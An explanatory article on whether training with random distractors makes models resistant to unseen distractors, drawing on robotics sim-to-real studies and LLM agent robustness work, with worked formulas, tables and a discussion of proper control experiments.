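# Training agents in randomized distracting environments: does resistance to distraction generalize?

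## Domain randomization, distractors and what general resistance would mean

Domain randomization is a method of training a robot or a computer model in many randomly varied versions of a simulated environment, so that the behaviour it learns also works in environments it was not trained in. Roboticists adopted it because no simulator matches the physical world exactly. Researchers have since applied the idea to image recognition and language models, often by varying irrelevant clutter such as extra objects, moving backgrounds or stray text. They hope that a model trained with enough clutter will learn to ignore it. It is unclear whether such a model learns to ignore irrelevant things in general or only the kinds it was trained with. A robot trained among toy blocks, for example, might still be distracted by other objects.

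### Training in simulation and the reality gap

Simulation appeals to roboticists because reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards the ones that earn reward, takes so many trials. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) notes that the learner often needs several hundred thousand to a few million attempted actions, which might take a physical robot thousands of hours. Simulated robots can't injure anyone when they fall, and current simulators run thousands of them in parallel on graphics processors.

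Training in simulation has a drawback that roboticists call the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and lists many causes. Simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend under load. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops when the motors pull hardest. Simulators also simplify friction and contact to keep the computation fast. A policy, the rule by which a robot picks its next action from what it observes, can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors and then fail on the hardware.

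Aljalbout and colleagues keep the reality gap apart from the performance gap, which is the difference between the scores J of one policy π in the two places:

G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. If a policy pushes a box equally well over smooth and rough tables, an error in the simulated table's roughness doesn't affect its performance. Domain randomization leaves the simulator inaccurate and tries to make the policy insensitive to the inaccuracy. Before each simulated attempt, a program draws new values for masses, friction, delays, sensor noise, colours, lighting or the position of the camera. With enough variety, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation", as Tobin and colleagues put it in the paper that gave the term its current use. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues,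 2021) traces the practice, which is older than the term, to the 1990s, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to the sensors and actuators of simulated robots and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real machine.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let ξ stand for the settings of one environment (its friction, its lighting, the objects lying about) and p for the probability distribution from which the designer draws those settings. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the model, and L(θ, ξ) for its loss, a number that is high when the model does badly in environment ξ. Domain randomization looks for the parameters that

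minimize over θ: E_{ξ∼p} [ L(θ, ξ) ]

where E is the expectation, the average over all the environments that p can produce. Muratore and colleagues write the same thing as a maximization of expected reward, and they point to this outer average as the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning in a single environment. Most designers fix p in advance, though some schedules widen it as the model improves.

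Robust control, an older branch of engineering, starts from a different objective. It takes a set Ξ of possible environments and asks for the parameters that

minimize over θ: max_{ξ∈Ξ} L(θ, ξ)

so that only the worst environment counts. The two can disagree about which policy is better. Suppose policy A has a loss of 1 in nine environments and 11 in the tenth, while policy B has a loss of 3 in all ten. A has the lower average (2 against 3) and B the lower maximum (3 against 11). Training on the average can therefore leave a model with a severe weakness, provided the circumstances that expose it are rare under p.

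In worst-case training, an unconstrained adversary can always build an environment in which no policy succeeds, as Muratore and colleagues note, and a learner that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) offers one solution by training the adversary to maximize regret, approximated by the difference between two agents' rewards in the same environment. Impossible environments then no longer help the adversary, because both agents fail in them and their rewards differ little.

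Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared domain randomization with robust control on a textbook problem, where an engineer estimates a linear system from N experiments and then designs a controller for it. They proved that with a well-chosen distribution, the randomized controller's shortfall from the best controller shrinks at the best rate any method can reach as N grows. Their bound for a version of robust control that minimizes the worst-case shortfall also falls as 1/N, but with a larger constant factor, which they attribute to excessive caution. When data are scarce, robust control can do better, because it can stabilize a system from a much coarser estimate.

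The proof depends on choosing p well, and in practice people choose it by hand. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) showed that this choice strongly affects how policies perform on the real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) proved that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without any real-world training samples. It models the simulator as a set of environments with tunable parameters such as friction, and the real world as one unknown setting of those parameters. A distractor that nobody built into the simulator doesn't correspond to any setting, so neither the average nor the maximum includes a term for it. Any resistance to it has to come from how the model generalizes.

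### Distractors, distortions and attacks

A distractor is content in the input that is irrelevant to the task and should not change the correct answer or action. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, apply this idea to agents by inserting a controlled amount of text into what the agent reads. They choose the text so that the best policy for the goal stays the same, and the text has no effect on the environment itself.

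Whether a piece of text is a distractor depends on the right answer, not on how the model responds to the text. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured the effect of short prefixes on the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The prefix "Computers are useful" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris" is no more informative about Germany, yet it raised the score by 1.8, presumably because it shows what form the answer should take. A prefix naming Munich as the capital of Germany lowered the score by 2.6. The Munich prefix is a poor example of a distractor, since it gives a different answer to the same question, and a model instructed to trust its documents might be right to follow it.

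A distractor family is a group of distractors produced in the same way, such as extra objects on a table, video backgrounds or irrelevant documents. The training set in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for instance, mixes random documents, random chat histories and hard negatives, which are distractors written to resemble the question or the useful information. Grouping distractors this way is convenient because the experimenter controls how they are produced, but it is somewhat arbitrary because a model may handle the products of two methods in much the same way. Research on image recognition offers a way to check for this. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two kinds of image damage "overlap" when networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. If two distractor families overlap heavily, a model that trains on one and then resists the other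 has shown only modest generalization.

Image damage of that kind is a distortion, and distortions differ from distractors in what they demand. Fog or low contrast weakens the signal, so the model has to manage with less information. A distractor leaves the signal whole and puts something beside it, so the model has to select. Attacks are different again, because somebody designs them to defeat a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) contains a pair of formulas for a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y:

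robustness to corruptions: E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

robustness to attacks: min_{‖δ‖<b} P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here c is a corruption drawn from a collection C, and δ is a change to the image, of size less than b, chosen to do the most harm. This is again the difference between the average case, for corruptions, and the worst case, for attacks. Resistance to one does not automatically bring resistance to the other. In the experiments of *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), standard adversarial training strongly reduced robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and contrast. Success against accidental clutter is likewise weak evidence of resistance to clutter chosen by an opponent.

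### Language models, agents and how they train

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it reads an observation, such as a web page or a program's output, and writes an action, such as a click or a tool call. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. Often the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Developers have two main ways to train such a model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example answers, and a designer who wants resistance to distraction adds distractors to the input while leaving the example answer as it was. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own rollouts and a program scores them. The designer then adds distractors to the observations and leaves the scoring alone. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs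 N rollouts of the same task, with rewards R_1 to R_N, and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = ( R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_N) ) / std(R_1, …, R_N)

where std is the standard deviation. Actions in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others less. Two successes in four attempts give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four attempts fail, every numerator is zero and the rewards teach nothing, and the same goes for four successes. A distractor that derails every attempt is thus as useless for training as one that derails none.

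Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating the difference between an agent's training tasks and its working conditions as a reality gap like the one in robotics, and they recommend domain randomization as a remedy. The parallel is reasonable, since an agent's training environment simplifies messy web pages and unreliable software much as a physics simulator simplifies a kitchen. The agent's case is harder, though, because nobody can list the range of irrelevant things that might appear in a text the way one can give a plausible range for friction.

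### Four tests, and why each needs a control

Resistance to distraction can mean several things, depending on what is new at test time. For example, an agent might learn to handle refund requests while unrelated news articles appear in its input.

| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-family test | New members of a trained family | News articles that were absent from training |
| Stronger distractors | More of them, longer ones or more tempting ones | Ten articles where training had one |
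| Held-out-family test | A whole family that training left out | Old chat logs |
| New task | The job itself | Booking flights, with news articles in the input |

Success on unseen articles shows that the agent did not simply memorize the ones in its training data. Only the held-out family of distractors directly tests whether it has learned to ignore irrelevant material in general. The new task tests whether its resistance extends beyond handling refunds. An experimenter can also combine the tests, and chat logs in a flight-booking task would be the hardest combination in the table.

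None of these tests means much without a control model that starts from the same point and gets the same training without the distractors. An agent may ignore unseen articles because it could already do so before training. Ten articles may do no more harm than one. A held-out family of distractors may be weak, in which case high scores on it prove nothing. Results on a new task are even harder to interpret, since any further training can raise or lower a model's performance elsewhere, with or without distractors. Comparing the model before and after training is not enough either, because training on refunds makes it better at refunds, and a more competent agent is often harder to distract.

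Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, made the comparison needed to test whether training on some kinds of perturbation helps with another. Their agents had to pick the correct software tool, and in one family of test cases the tools had misleading names and descriptions. A control model trained on clean examples was right in 18.8% of those cases. A model trained on typing errors, rephrasings and duplicate tools, but no misleading labels, was right in 23.0%. A third model, whose training set was the same size but included misleading labels, was right in 30.3%. Training on other families therefore added 4.2 points, a bit over a third of the 11.5 points gained when the training included misleading labels. The control is needed to measure the 4.2-point gain, and the third model to judge whether it is large. One might still object that duplicate tools and misleading labels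 are similar, since both force a choice between tools that look alike.

Models also differ in how well they do when nothing disturbs them. Clean performance is the score on the same tasks with no distractors added, and relative loss is the share of it that the distractors take away:

relative loss = (clean score − score with distractors) / clean score

A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative loss of 25%. If the measure is an error, such as a distance in centimetres, the equivalent is how much the error grows. Relative loss should always be reported with the scores themselves. Across all the disturbances that Zhou and colleagues tried, LoopTool-32B fell from 77.9% to 50.8%, a relative loss of 35%, and MUA-RL-14B fell from 62.8% to 47.0%, a relative loss of 25%. MUA-RL-14B had the smaller relative loss but still got fewer tasks right under disturbance. A model that is bad at the task to begin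 with can even have a relative loss near zero.

### A linear model of what carries over

A very small model shows how training on one distractor can succeed completely and do nothing about another. Let the target y depend on a single input x, say y = x. The model also receives two distractors, d₁ and d₂, and predicts

ŷ = w·x + u·d₁ + v·d₂

The ideal weights are w = 1, u = 0 and v = 0. Suppose that x, d₁ and d₂ vary independently around zero, and that in training d₁ takes random values with variance s² while d₂ is always zero. The expected squared error in training is then

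E[(ŷ − y)²] = (w − 1)²·E[x²] + u²·s²

Each step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill. The slope of this error with respect to u is 2us², so each step shrinks u by a constant fraction until it is practically zero. The formula does not contain v, so the slope with respect to v is always zero and v stays where it started.

Suppose v starts at 0.5 and d₂ appears at test time with a variance of 4. The added squared error is v² × 4 = 0.25 × 4 = 1. More training does not reduce this error, and neither does a wider range of values for d₁, which only makes u shrink faster. Once u reaches zero, the model perfectly passes both the in-family test and the test with stronger distractors. On the held-out family, it does exactly as badly as a control that never saw a distractor.

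Now let both distractors reach the prediction through one shared feature:

ŷ = w·x + u·(d₁ + c·d₂)

The constant c sets how strongly d₂ drives the feature. Training is the same as before, with d₂ always zero, and u again falls to zero. Because d₂ can affect the prediction only through u, the resistance carries over fully to a distractor that was absent from training. With u = 0.5 initially and c = 1, d₂ adds an error of 1 at test time before training and 0 afterwards.

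In a mixed case, d₂ acts through both the common feature and a private weight v, so its total influence is u·c + v. If u and v both start at 0.5 and c is 1, the added error is (0.5 + 0.5)² × 4 = 4 before training and 1 after it, a reduction of three quarters. If v starts at −0.5 instead, the two routes cancel and the untrained model has no added error. Training then removes only the shared route, which raises the added error from 0 to 1. Learning to ignore one family can therefore make a model worse on another, which is one more reason to insist on a control.

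Deep networks fall between these extremes. An irrelevant news article and an irrelevant chat log pass through mostly the same weights, so training rarely leaves a weight completely untouched. Transfer still isn't guaranteed, because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can learn conditional rules. If news articles are the only distractors in training, "disregard anything that looks like a news article" lowers the training loss as much as "disregard anything irrelevant", so the objective doesn't favour the broader rule. Which rule the network learns depends on its architecture, what it learned earlier and how varied the training distractors are, and can only be determined by testing.

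Language models provide some direct evidence of shared routes. Kukreja and colleagues put unrelated sentences or paragraphs in front of simple factual questions and looked for attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) whose support for the right answer weakened when they attended to the irrelevant text. They picked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They then turned to four other tasks, with distractors that included irrelevant arithmetic facts, encyclopedia paragraphs and medical abstracts. Blocking the same heads from reading the context at the point where the model forms its answer restored between 48.5% and 63.3% of the accuracy lost to the distractors, so c in the linear model is not zero.

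The same experiments show that distractors may share a route with useful information, which the linear model leaves out. Suppose the model sees only the sum x + d₁, each part with variance 1, and multiplies it by u. The best u is 1 without distractors and 1/2 with them. Changing u from 1 to 1/2 lowers the error under distraction from 1 to 0.5 but raises the clean error from 0 to 0.25. Something similar happened when Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of a whole block of middle-layer heads with what the heads produce when there is no context. The repair restored 41% to 90% of the lost support for the right answer, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of context that contained the answer. Targeting their ten heads worked better and largely preserved that benefit.

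These results come from models of about seven billion parameters that were already trained, and the blocking works only if someone marks which part of the input is context. A common route exists, but Kukreja and colleagues did not train any models on distractors, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on one family of distractors would close that route for the others.

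## An object detector trained on random tabletop scenes

In their 2017 paper on domain randomization, Tobin and colleagues tested whether training with distractors makes a model resist them. Their detector estimates the position of a particular object on a table from a single webcam image. They trained it only on simulated images and tested it on photographs of a real table. They also trained a version without distractors, a control that many later experiments lack.

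### Random scenes and real photographs

The targets were eight simple solids, including a cone, a cube, a cylinder and a hexagonal prism, each with its own detector. For every training image, a program put the target at a random spot on a simulated table and added up to 10 distractors from the same set of shapes. It drew new textures for the objects, the table, the floor, the background and the robot, each time choosing a flat colour, a blend of two colours or a checkerboard. It also varied the number, position and characteristics of the lights. The camera moved within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and changed its field of view by up to 5%. The program then added random noise to the image. It did not randomize physics, since friction and mass don't affect a still image, though later projects did.

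The target's texture changed from image to image, so the network could distinguish it from the distractors only by its shape and size, not by its colour.

The network was a modified VGG-16, a standard design for image recognition, with smaller final layers that produce three coordinates. Training minimized the squared distance between the estimated position p̂ and the true position p:

loss = ‖p̂ − p‖²

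Moving a distractor changes the image but not p, so any effect it has on p̂ adds to the error on average. With enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did almost as well as one first trained on real photographs. Tobin and colleagues had expected that earlier training to be necessary. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the program used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

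The test used 480 photographs, 60 for each of the eight solids. Of each 60, 20 showed the target alone, 20 showed it with distractors, and 20 showed it with distractors and partly hidden behind another object. The mean error across the solids was about 1.0 cm for the target alone, 1.2 cm with distractors, and 1.6 cm when the target was also partly hidden. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the reality gap had narrowed but not closed.

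### Removing the distractors from training

To find out which ingredients mattered, Tobin and colleagues trained further detectors on 20,000 images each, leaving out one kind of variation at a time. The average errors on real photographs, in centimetres, were:

| Training | Target alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
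| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Distractors raised the error of the full method by about 40%, but they made the error of the detector trained without them almost five times as large. That detector was nearly as accurate as the other when the target was alone, so it wasn't worse in general. A plausible explanation is that it had never needed to tell objects apart, because its training scenes had only one object, so finding any object meant finding the target.

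For the full method this was an in-family test, because the distractors in the photographs were the same kinds of solid as in training. For the detector trained without distractors, the test was closer to a held-out-family one, because its training included random textures, lights and camera positions but no extra objects. Its 7.2 cm error suggests that resistance to those kinds of variation carried over poorly to clutter. Some resistance may still have carried over, since a detector trained with no randomization at all might have done even worse.

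### Unfamiliar groceries

Tobin and colleagues also tested two of their most reliable detectors on a robot, which used the detectors' estimates to reach for the target. The robot made one attempt in each of 20 increasingly cluttered scenes per detector, and picked up the target in 38 of the 40 attempts. Some distractors lay in positions that training had not included, such as a hexagonal prism on its side, and some were the same colour as the target.

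They then trained a detector to find a can of Spam among geometric distractors. At test time they replaced the distractors with other food items from the YCB set, a collection of everyday objects that many robotics laboratories use. The robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials. Of the 2017 experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the detector had learned to ignore irrelevant objects in general.

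The groceries were new, but they belonged to the same broad family as the training solids. Both are rigid, roughly hand-sized objects placed on a table near the target. Much of the food in the YCB set comes in cans and boxes, which resemble the cylinders and rectangular prisms in the training scenes, and the printed labels are not so different from the random textures. A held-out family would need a different kind of distractor, such as a person's hand reaching across the table, a poster showing a can of Spam, or a background video, which other researchers have tried with simulated robots.

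Ten trials are also too few to estimate the robot's reliability precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for 9 successes in 10 runs from about 55% to 99.7%, and a robot that succeeds 70% of the time would do at least this well in about one of every seven sets of ten trials. The result can't show whether groceries were harder to ignore than solids, since one failure in ten is statistically compatible with the earlier two in forty. There was also no control detector trained to find the can without distractors. Given the 7.2 cm error in the ablation, such a detector would probably have struggled. It is therefore reasonable to think that training with plain solids helped with the groceries, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

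### Distractors in the target's colour

Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, tested unseen distractors more thoroughly. Their networks, which they based on the design from 2017, estimated both the position and the orientation of a simple solid. They compared five training sets:

- random plain colours behind the target
- the same with photographs as backgrounds
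- the same with random background textures
- the same with random geometric distractors
- the same with both textures and distractors

The test used 110 real photographs for each of four targets, with varied backgrounds and with distractors that were not in the training scenes, such as a cup, a book and a candle.

Training with both textures and distractors gave the lowest errors. For estimating position, distractors alone helped more than textures alone. The sets with plain colours and with photographic backgrounds did worst. The result for photographs is a little surprising, because they came from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of objects, and so contained plenty of irrelevant things. Apparently a flat picture of clutter behind the target helped less than solid objects around it. Since the cup, book and candle were absent from all five training sets, the advantage of training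 with geometric distractors is better evidence of generalization than the ten trials with groceries, though it is still limited to objects on a table.

Even the best networks could miss the target when a distractor had the same colour, or when the scene was very dark or very crowded. Alghonaim and Johns illustrate these failures with example images, so it is hard to say how common they were. The colour failures probably occurred because they kept the target's colour in the training images within 10% of its real one, whereas Tobin and colleagues had given the target random textures. A network that has to find a blue cube among shapes of random colours can do well by ignoring whatever isn't blue. That rule also works for a candle or a book it has never seen, as long as the object isn't blue.

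The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that colour randomization prevents the failure. But it shows that a model can resist almost every new distractor in a test and still have learned a narrow rule. Randomizing the colour removes that shortcut, but it also removes a cue that would usually help.

### Building a preference for nearby objects into the model

A robot can also become harder to distract through its architecture, without any distractors in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Locality to Boost Sample Efficiency in Robotic Manipulation*, designed a model called SGRv2 around the assumption that a robot's next action depends mainly on the target and its immediate surroundings. The model learns by imitating demonstrations. Its input is a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space that depth cameras measure on the surfaces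 in view. Each point i, at position p_i, makes its own guess about where the gripper should go by adding a displacement Δ_i. The model then combines the guesses:

gripper position = Σ_i w_i (p_i + Δ_i), where Σ_i w_i = 1

The weights w_i are learned too. Suppose the guesses from a distractor's points are all 30 cm off in the same direction, and all the other guesses are exactly right. If the distractor's points make up a tenth of the cloud and all weights are equal, the gripper misses by 3 cm. If those points have only 2% of the total weight, it misses by 0.6 cm. The formula doesn't guarantee that points on an unfamiliar object will get low weights, so this has to be tested.

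Zhang and colleagues trained SGRv2 and a rival model, RVT, on simulated tasks with no distractors. They then added unseen objects, such as YCB items and basketballs, to three of the tasks. The success rates were:

| Task | Model | Clean | With distractors | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off a grill | RVT | 90.5% | 65.0% | 28% |
| | SGRv2 | 96.5% | 92.4% | 4% |
| Put a phone on its base | RVT | 62.3% | 2.5% | 96% |
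| | SGRv2 | 84.1% | 80.4% | 4% |
| Push buttons | RVT | 90.4% | 67.5% | 25% |
| | SGRv2 | 93.2% | 81.7% | 12% |

SGRv2 lost much less, although neither model had trained with distractors. A control for distractor training therefore needs to have the same architecture.

It is less clear which part of SGRv2 is responsible. Zhang and colleagues showed that equal weights lower its average success from 53.2% to 44.2%, but they made that comparison on 26 tasks without distractors. SGRv2 also uses image features from CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. In one test, a real robot had to move a cup of a named colour while two other cups stood nearby. When the colours were absent from the demonstrations, SGRv2 succeeded in 70% of trials with the CLIP features and in none without them. The target was new as well, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distractors, but it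 suggests that earlier training on images can matter as much as the weighting.

Later designs also separate finding the target from moving the arm. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, a 2025 paper on one such design, reports about 80% success in its heaviest clutter, where earlier models fell below 10%. However, the distractors were objects used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how the design handles unfamiliar ones.

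### Robot models in 2025 and 2026

Much of current robotics uses vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that usually learn from images and text first and then learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers still train them with domain randomization. For example, *SimVLA* (2026) varies the camera, the kitchen, the objects, the lighting and the robot's dynamics before moving a model from simulation to a real robot. But clutter remains a serious problem for VLA models. Training with distractors seems to help, but few experiments measure how much of the improvement comes from the distractors themselves.

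*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLA models in 6,000 simulated scenes, each with 1 to 12 household objects as distractors. The success rate of π0, one of the stronger models, fell from 71% to 47%, a relative loss of 34%. SpatialVLA's fell from 59% to 24%, a relative loss of 59%. Some of this harm was physical rather than perceptual, since robots also bumped into distractors or had trouble gripping.

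They then trained π0 for a real robot arm. With 42 demonstrations per skill and no distractors, it succeeded in 47% of test scenes, which had 0 to 16 distractors. After they added 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill, success rose to 65%. The arrangements differed from those in the test, but the types of distractor were fixed. Adding these demonstrations also roughly doubled the training data, so some of the 18-point gain may come from having more demonstrations rather than from the clutter. A fair control would have added 45 demonstrations per skill without distractors.

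A model can also look resistant to distraction because it pays little attention to the scene. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that extra objects barely affected several VLA models, including π0, in simulated tasks. When they moved the target instead, success dropped sharply, and they concluded that the models had memorized where the target usually stood. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, did almost as well on one group of tasks without an instruction as with one. When the researchers changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry on with the original task. A robot that always reaches for the same place can resist distractors without looking for the target, so tests with distractors should move the target as well.

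In *WorldAug*, Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) did vary the target's position, and they randomized a physical table instead of a simulated one. One robot picked up blocks and placed them on a mat, while another added and rearranged distractors between attempts. They trained the VLA model π0.5 on the resulting 480 demonstrations. It succeeded in 95.8% of trials with the target alone and 66.7% with all 11 other objects on the table, a relative loss of 30%. A model trained on only 16 demonstrations succeeded in 8.3% and 4.2%. A model they trained on 184 demonstrations without distractors would have been a more useful comparison, but they tested it only on an uncluttered table.

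In follow-up tests with the target in roughly its usual place, increasing the number of distractors of the target's colour from one to six cut success from 85.7% to 20.8%. With distractors that shared its shape but not its colour, success fell only from 92.9% to 77.8%. The training scenes contained at most three distractors in the target's colour, so six were a stronger distraction than the model had trained on. Six distractors with the target's shape also exceeded what it had seen in training, but they did far less harm. The model apparently relied on colour to find its target, much as the networks of Alghonaim and Johns seem to have done six years earlier. Its broadly randomized training scenes included similar-looking objects, but it did not become good at telling them apart.

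The most informative comparison comes from Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on five tasks in simulation, with 100 demonstrations per task, and varied either nothing, one factor or several. Then they tested each version on a real robot, with the target in several positions, both on a clear table and with 2, 4 or 8 distractors. Pooling their trials across the five tasks gives these success rates:

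| Varied in training | Clear table | With distractors | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% | 3.9% | 67% |
| Distractors | 13.3% | 8.9% | 33% |
| Background | 23.3% | 7.8% | 67% |
| Lighting | 21.7% | 6.4% | 71% |
| Camera position | 34.2% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Table height | 41.7% | 15.3% | 63% |
| All five factors | 50.8% | 25.3% | 50% |

Only the versions trained with distractors had a clearly lower relative loss. Varying the background, lighting, camera or table height left the relative loss about the same as with no variation. This agrees with the 2017 ablation, in which a detector trained with random textures, lights and camera positions still failed among extra objects. The figures are rough because the models seldom succeeded. The version trained with distractors alone completed the task in 16 of 120 attempts on a clear table and 32 of 360 among distractors.

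Varying the table height during training led to a higher success rate among distractors than training with distractors did (15.3% against 8.9%). It did not specifically make the robot resistant to clutter, but it made the robot much better at its tasks. For someone who needs a working robot, improving general competence may be more useful than training with distractors. Varying all five factors together gave the best resistance and the highest success rate, though distractors still halved the number of successes.

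## A robot hand trained in simulations that grow steadily more varied

In the tabletop experiments, people decided in advance how much each factor would vary. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated that decision. The OpenAI team trained a human-like robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and a program widened the variation whenever the hand performed well. They called this automatic domain randomization. They also argued that a system with memory can identify what kind of environment it is in and adapt, which is a different way of generalizing than learning to ignore the variation.

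Ordinary software computes the moves that solve the cube, so the hand only has to carry them out. The hand either gives the top face a quarter turn or flips the whole cube to bring another face to the top. One neural network estimates the cube's position from three cameras. A second, the policy, moves the fingers. Its memory is an internal state that it updates at every step.

### How the ranges grow

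Each simulated property, such as the cube's size or the strength of gravity, has a setting λ that the program draws at random from a range. At first both ends of every range sit at a value calibrated on the real robot, so there is only one environment. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Half of the time, it draws all the settings from their current ranges and trains the policy in the resulting environment.
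2. The rest of the time, it picks one property and one end of its range, fixes the property at exactly that value and draws the others as usual. It records how many moves the policy completes, up to 50. The policy trains on these attempts too.
3. After 240 results for the same end, it takes their average. If the average is 20 or more, that end moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward by 0.02. Otherwise it stays put.

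Testing at the edge matters because an average over the whole range could hide failures at the extremes.

For the size of the cube, the formula is

width = 5.7 cm × e^(0.15λ)

with λ = 0 at the start. Suppose the upper end has reached 0.50, a cube 6.14 cm wide, and the policy averages 23 moves there. The end moves to 0.52, or 6.16 cm. If the next 240 attempts average 14 moves, nothing changes, and if a later batch averages 9, the end goes back to 0.50. When training finished, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, so λ ran from about −1 to 1. Each end had therefore moved outward at least 50 times, which takes at least 12,000 attempts.

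### Growing ranges against fixed ones

The fairest comparison used an easier task, in which the hand turns a plain block to up to 50 target orientations in a row. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with fixed, hand-chosen ranges and another with growing ranges, both for just under 14 days and with otherwise identical settings. In 10 trials each on the real hand, the fixed-range policy averaged 2.7 successes and the growing-range policy averaged 13.3. In simulation, the fixed-range policy did slightly better (42.5 against 40.5), but the test used the same ranges that policy had trained on.

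Outdated tuning explains part of the difference. The fixed ranges came from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), and nobody had readjusted them after the hardware changed. The old policy averaged 18.8 successes in 2018 but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again on the newer equipment. Automatic widening saved them from repeating months of manual tuning, but this comparison doesn't show that it beats well-tuned fixed ranges.

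They isolated the effect of the schedule in simulation. They took the ranges that automatic widening had reached at four stages and trained a new policy from scratch with each set of ranges held fixed. The policy trained with growing ranges became good much sooner than any of these, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. This result is the main argument for widening gradually. A policy that starts in very difficult environments seldom succeeds, so it gets little reward to learn from. They did not try the fixed-range policies on the real hand, and it's unclear whether longer training would have let them catch up.

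For the Rubik's cube, every trial used the same randomly chosen scramble, which takes 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 moves. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as the reverse and easier to set up. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, failed to complete a move within 128 seconds or reached 50 moves. Each policy had 10 trials:

| Training | Face angles from | Mean moves | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
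|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Growing ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Growing ranges, months (XL) | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Growing ranges, months (XXL) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same XXL policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Only the two-week policies had equal training, and they differ by two moves, with a standard error of about 1.1. The stronger results came from months of training with more computing power, and there is no fixed-range policy with that much training to compare them with. The best policy reached 50 moves in two of 10 trials and stopped at 42, one short of the full scramble, in another. The 95% confidence interval for its 20% success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Robot hands have since improved at the task. *FINGR* (2026) describes one that solves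 scrambled cubes by turning two of the layers, putting the cube down on a table when it needs a different grip.

### A glove, a blanket and a plush giraffe

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several turns and flips under each condition. The team did not score these tests, state the number of trials, or try any other policy under the same conditions. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), adds only that the hand managed most moves, though not at its best.

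The simulator did not include gloves or giraffes, but some of the disturbances resembled variations it did include. A glove changes the friction and geometry of the hand, and the simulator had varied both. It had also applied random forces to every piece of the cube, so a poke was arguably a new example from a family of disturbances used in training. The blanket is a better candidate for a held-out family, because the visual variations covered lighting, colours, camera positions and image noise, but nothing draped over the cube.

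The random forces came from small neural networks with weights that the program drew at random for each attempt. Akkaya and colleagues had also tried training an adversary to make the policy fail. Training with the random networks led to better performance in other simulations, which the researchers attributed to greater variety. If the same is true of distractors, a varied set may be better for training than the most harmful ones.

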